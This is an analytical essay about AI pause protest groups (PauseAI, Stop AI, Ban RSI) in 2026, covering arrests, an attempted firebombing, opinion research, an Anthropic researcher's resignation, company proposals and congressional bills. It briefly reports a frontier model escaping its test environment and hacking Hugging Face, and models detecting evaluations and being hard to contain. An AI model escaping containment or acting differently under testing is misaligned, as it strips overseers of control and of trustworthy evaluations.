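The movement's best-known split is over breaking the law. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation that PauseAI has since disendorsed, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out".

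In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to Transformer, another Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference that month and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. The trust helps govern the company. The accusation is the harshest form of the recklessness charge, since it blames someone for deaths that have not happened.

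The split between PauseAI and Stop AI doesn't match the split between warning and condemning. Elmore has held a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which would have suited either group's protest. Their quarrel resembles the one at Rocky Flats, where people who agreed that the bomb was evil disagreed about whether to leave the railway tracks on time. Lawbreaking in 2026 doesn't follow the framing either. Police arrested people protesting about extinction at Anthropic's doors and about jobs, water and corruption at OpenAI's Washington office, while protesters in the July march and the October walkout made the same kinds of argument at ordinary rallies.

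Breaking the law by sitting in a doorway is very different from violence, but Stop AI has also had trouble over alleged violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after reported threats from Kirchner. Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. The group later said it had removed both founders during 2025, so Reichstadter was no longer a member when police arrested him at Anthropic a year later.

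In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never belonged to either, although he had posted in their public forums. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. If she is right, warnings of risk can inspire extremism as readily as the moral condemnation behind the attacks on Huntingdon's staff. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology, and thought ignoring their concerns would feed resentment.

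Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Elmore explains her restraint by saying she wants "democratic change through democratic means", which makes sense for a campaign that needs legislatures to pass laws and governments to sign a treaty. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack on Altman's home made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

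## What protests at AI laboratories have changed

In the fifteen months after the first hunger strikes, several of the protesters' hopes partly came true. A researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly over the danger, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development, chief executives called for a slowdown, and members of Congress wrote bills. But the laboratories are still building frontier models, and none of the bills has become law.

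Protests came before all of these events, but so did rapid advances in AI and a serious security incident. The main events of 2026 happened in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Nearly 200 people march in San Francisco for a conditional pause |
| April | Somebody tries to firebomb Sam Altman's home |
| 11 July | Hundreds march for a conditional pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the intrusion by OpenAI's software |
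| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce AI bills |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable holds its walkout |
| 19 November | Ban RSI rallies at Anthropic |
| 24 November | Axios reports that many laboratory staff fear their own models |

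The July march came 17 days before the employees' letter, but the disclosure about Hugging Face came only a week before it. The timing can't show which of the two led to the letter, so the reasons people gave for acting matter more.

### What the public objects to

The main protests at the laboratories are about risk, but much of the public's opposition to AI may be moral. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people about four uses of AI: art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people did not oppose using AI, but most opponents said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the respondents were representative samples of Americans, and most opponents would not change their minds even if AI proved safe.

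Taken at face value, these answers show consequence insensitivity. Protesters wouldn't need to persuade these respondents that AI is bad, but the respondents may not be very interested in a demand that ends once AI is safe.

There are good reasons to interpret the answers cautiously. When Edward Royzman and colleagues clarified a similar question about genetically modified food, nearly all the apparent moral absolutists no longer qualified as such. The four uses are also very different from frontier research. Someone who thinks it degrading to date a chatbot may have no opinion on whether Anthropic should train a more capable model. A person may also fear extinction and still be happy to use AI to check a contract.

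The researchers also found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's answers about all four uses. They take this as a sign that people start with a moral intuition and come up with reasons afterward. But a general fear of AI, or a dislike of the companies that sell it, would also turn a person against all four.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from letting it set criminal sentences to thanking it. Each person saw 12 of them and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each use. They were fairly independent of one another, so people can find a use unnatural without thinking it dangerous. This suggests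 that warnings about risk and moral objections can each appeal to some people whom the other would not.

Protests at laboratories can't have caused most of this moral feeling. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found that headlines about AI used moral language even more than those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. PauseAI was founded the following May, and the headlines end before anyone went on hunger strike at Anthropic. ChatGPT, which millions of people could try, seems to have provoked the reaction.

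Journalists' habits are another influence. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the lesson of news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles about AI were much more likely to urge caution, and 33 per cent were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary lessons shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. North Americans may therefore read a good deal about AI's dangers because their journalists favour bad news on any subject.

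Moral feeling seems to affect what people do. According to the summary on Marginal Revolution, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 per cent less, even where it would have helped them. The opposition preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days. This is encouraging for a consumer campaign such as QuitGPT, but less useful to Ban RSI, because a company can lose customers and still use AI to build better AI.

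### When fear supports the race

A successful warning can also make people want more AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, which the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the system helped to kill and in how much it decided by itself. People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

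The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. A person who thinks a technology is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own country must have it. AI companies argue much the same about geopolitical adversaries when protesters ask them to stop. So a campaign that convinced the public that AI is terribly dangerous could also strengthen the case for racing to build it. But the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated, and a person can want armed forces to have AI while also wanting every country to stop making it more powerful.

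In the same survey, people who thought it wrong in principle for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept fully autonomous killing, which was the least popular use in every country. But this moral objection had much less influence on their view of military AI in general.

The best predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was. Eriksson and colleagues cite a German study of 71 AI scenarios that also found benefits mattered more than risks. If that holds for frontier research, protesters who say AI will take jobs and ruin pensions may find it easier to change people's minds than those who predict extinction. Opponents of animal experiments similarly began to call the experiments useless. Ban RSI would find it hard to say the same of AI, because its whole case assumes that the technology will work.

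### After the attack on Altman's home

The attempted firebombing in April was probably the greatest threat to the movement's reputation. In experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, vandalism and roadblocks reduced support for movements, so an attack on somebody's house could well do more harm. But the suspect was not a member of PauseAI or Stop AI, so the damage would depend on whether the public blamed those groups anyway.

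The movement's standing did not obviously collapse afterwards. The July march was larger than the one in March, and in October a coalition that included national unions let an organiser from Stop the AI Race speak at its rally. Altman endorsed a slowdown in September, five months after the attack on his home. This evidence is indirect, since marchers are the people least likely to be put off and a chief executive has many reasons for taking a position. In July the Hugging Face incident also gave people a new reason to worry, which could have hidden any loss of sympathy in the spring.

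### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. Coxon, who had done the work himself, was making the recklessness charge, including its complaint about consent.

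Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he stayed at Anthropic. The two researchers agree about the danger but disagree about whether working at Anthropic helps to reduce it, so a campaign that had persuaded both of them that AI was dangerous would have led only one to resign. The same kind of disagreement separated David Parnas from colleagues who stayed on the missile defence panel.

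There is little sign that protesters persuaded either. Coxon could have learned nearly all of the reasons he gave Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, through his work. He said his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, because they now detect when researchers are testing them and reason about it. He also pointed to recent cyber incidents at AI companies. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he expected that it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

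Coxon's resignation may even have influenced the protesters. Ten weeks after Coxon used the phrase "gambling with our lives", Ban RSI used it to announce its November rally, though the phrase is common enough for the organisers to have thought of it themselves. But the resignation gave protesters an insider they could point to, and it reached far more people than any march. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post written five days later, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of the resignation, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received.

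Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic reacted very differently from the Pantex workers whom a bishop had urged to resign. His resignation prompted many messages within the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Some colleagues called his account "broadly accurate", and Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic's staff could accept the charge that their work was dangerous without changing their views, because many already believed it when they joined.

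### The dispute over Coxon's background

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says most reporters got Coxon's story backwards, alleging that Coxon had ties to effective altruism before working on a frontier model. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, measuring it as carefully as possible, and many consider advanced AI the greatest threat to humanity's future. Goertzel says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and received a scholarship the next year from a foundation that funds effective altruist causes. He concedes that the records no longer seem to be public and that the exact size of the scholarship is gossip.

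Goertzel concludes that Coxon joined the laboratories to change them from inside and timed his departure for maximum effect, with help from an organised network. The evidence for a plan is thin and consists mostly of Coxon's connections and the timing. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fears are sincere, and resigning cost Coxon his Anthropic shares. He left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

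If Goertzel is right about the earlier ties, Coxon was already worried when he took the job and grew more so, and neither a protest nor the work itself converted him. That would make him less like Donald Barnes, who slowly came to doubt his own monkey experiments. It would still be significant that someone who started with those fears could no longer justify the job after three years. His background has no bearing on whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, and Hubinger says it doesn't have one.

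### Letters and private fears

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), a hostile article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, gives the number as 1,300.

As with the Star Wars pledge and the Project Maven letter, far more people were willing to sign than to resign. This letter was easier to sign than Maven's in one respect, because signers were asking the government to act and did not have to accuse their employer. It also complements the marchers' demand, since the kind of tools it requested could help companies verify a conditional pause.

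Outsiders helped with the letter, but they worked for nonprofit organisations. Wang reports that Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI provided organisational support, and links the leaders of one and the funders of the other to effective altruism. Wang presents the letter, the publicity about Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation as parts of a coordinated effort to win support for a slowdown. Shared funders and friends are weak evidence of coordination, because people who agree about a danger tend to know one another and give money to the same groups. Even in Wang's account, the Hugging Face incident gave the organisers their opportunity, and more than a thousand employees chose to sign.

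Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that by November many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. The report came out five days after a hundred people gathered outside one company for the Ban RSI rally, but the test results explain the employees' fears much better than the rally does.

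The best evidence that activists have reached Anthropic's staff comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times in November that some employees had begun asking whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if OpenAI did not. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes her report that Amodei rejected the idea and "urged staff members to stop listening to outside activists". He would have had little reason to say this unless he thought some of them were listening. But "outside activists" could as easily mean people who write essays or run nonprofits as hunger strikers. Anthropic also continued training, so any influence the activists had on staff did not change the company's decision.

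### How friendly a protest should be

Karthik Tadepalli found the Ban RSI (recursive self-improvement) rally encouraging but "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs, such as "Regulate AI now", made sense to anyone. Only insiders would understand others, such as "What did METR see?", which referred to a group that tests AI models, and "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", which was aimed at Anthropic. One speaker shouted "Shut it down!" to cheers, then hurried back to the microphone to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement.

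Tadepalli thinks that protesters with signs like these treat Anthropic as an ally who needs a scolding. The rally would look to a reporter like a quarrel among friends, and the public would not see why the matter was urgent. Michel Justen's account of the protest suggests why the crowd held back. It quotes Hu as saying, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people," though Hu added that well-meaning people had often done great harm out of naivety or motivated reasoning.

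The argument for gentler protests is that safety-minded employees could be valuable allies, and an aggressive protest might drive them away. Tadepalli answers with an experience from the 2022 strike by University of California graduate students. Many strikers liked their advisers and worried about hurting them. The organisers kept their message as harsh as before and explained that the dispute was collective, and every professor Tadepalli spoke to understood.

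The students are an imperfect comparison because they wanted better treatment from the university, which their advisers could support without giving up any research. Anthropic's employees do the work that Ban RSI wants to prohibit, so they have more reason to take criticism of the company personally. Lester Aronson's colleagues at the American Museum of Natural History reacted that way. But when Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, colleagues agreed with him. They may have accepted criticism from a colleague that they would resent from an outside protester.

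Part of the dispute is about the audience. The sign about pushing the frontier would mean little to a passer-by, but protesters used it to hold the company to its own words, as Google's employees did when they quoted "Don't be evil". Research on moral language inside organisations suggests that this is a good way to reach people who work there. It is a poor way to reach voters, whom Ban RSI also needs because it wants a law. The speaker's correction had the same problem. It was accurate, since the campaign would let Anthropic stay open, but it spoiled the best line of the speech.

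Anthropic's reputation for caution has complicated protests there from the start. In September 2025, in *hunger strike in front of anthropic by one guy concerned*, a supporter of Guido Reichstadter's fast admitted that Anthropic was "the more safety-conscious actor" and that protesting against the most reckless one might seem more sensible. The supporter's answer was partly practical, since Stop AI had already got into trouble for actions such as chaining people to OpenAI's premises, so the strikers would probably have had to leave there sooner.

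Raemon's post is severe about Anthropic but courteous to the people who work there. Its most serious new charge is that Anthropic steers governments towards "milquetoast regulations" that would not come close to making the world safe. Raemon believes, partly from talking to employees, that the company plans to build the most powerful AI it can still align and then use that AI to improve humanity's position. Raemon doesn't completely rule out this plan, but argues that startup founders are usually too optimistic about their plans, and that here the mistake could kill everyone rather than just lose investors some money.

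Raemon thinks some employees agree that the laboratories will have to stop, but believe it is "still not quite the time" to say so with full force. Protesters might have more success with these employees than with their colleagues, because these employees already accept the danger and the remedy and need to be persuaded only about the timing.

### What the companies have offered

Anthropic's written policy at first moved away from the protesters' demands. Two days before the march in March, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that the company had removed its commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more dangerous models. The change came after Reichstadter's fast and was part of the reason for the march.

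In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Hassabis's support was a step towards the conditional pause that hunger strikers had asked him to promise a year earlier, but it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to pause under any particular condition.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Ban RSI wants to prohibit this step, so the company and the protesters now agree about where the danger lies. They differ widely on the remedy, because Amodei would only delay the step and opposes a general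 pause.

Several things could explain the change of tone better than the protests. The models had become more capable and harder to monitor. A security incident had embarrassed OpenAI, and by July company leaders were already beginning to accept that a slowdown might be necessary. Coxon resigned in the same month as Amodei's call, and Amodei responded to him by name. Self-interest could also explain the change. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the companies that helped to write them. Anthropic could want rules that are too weak, as Raemon suspects, and that also keep others out, as Sacks suspects.

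Protesters may still have affected what the companies felt able to say, because a chief executive who asks for a 90-day delay looks moderate beside a crowd that wants a ban. But nobody has shown that this happened, and Amodei was warning about AI's dangers long before anyone marched on Anthropic.

### Bills in Congress

The clearest statement of a cause comes from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. He introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Lieu said in his press release that the danger from frontier models "is no longer theoretical", because one had escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day. The July march had passed OpenAI's office less than two weeks earlier, but Lieu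 cited the accident.

Wang's less flattering explanation is that both men had taken political donations from Anthropic. The company was the largest contributor on Obernolte's list and the second largest on Lieu's. Donations can buy access, but a company may also give to politicians who already agree with it. The donations also explain the timing of Lieu's bill less well than the incident does.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would give the protesters:

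- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Ban RSI also worries about models that a company never releases and uses only for its own research.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

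The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the marchers asked for. All three bills are risk-based, as the main protests are, and none would stop research that the government considered safe. They also resemble the rules that followed earlier warnings about genetic engineering and dangerous viruses, when officials' first response was to introduce safeguards.

The history of gain-of-function research suggests how the protests could matter later. Critics of that research had a proposal ready when circumstances changed, and Ban RSI has likewise described a specific practice that a legislature could forbid. If there is a worse accident than the one at Hugging Face, members of Congress will look for a quick response, and they may find Ban RSI's proposal useful even if they took no part in the protests. For now, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures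 would take 18 months to start.
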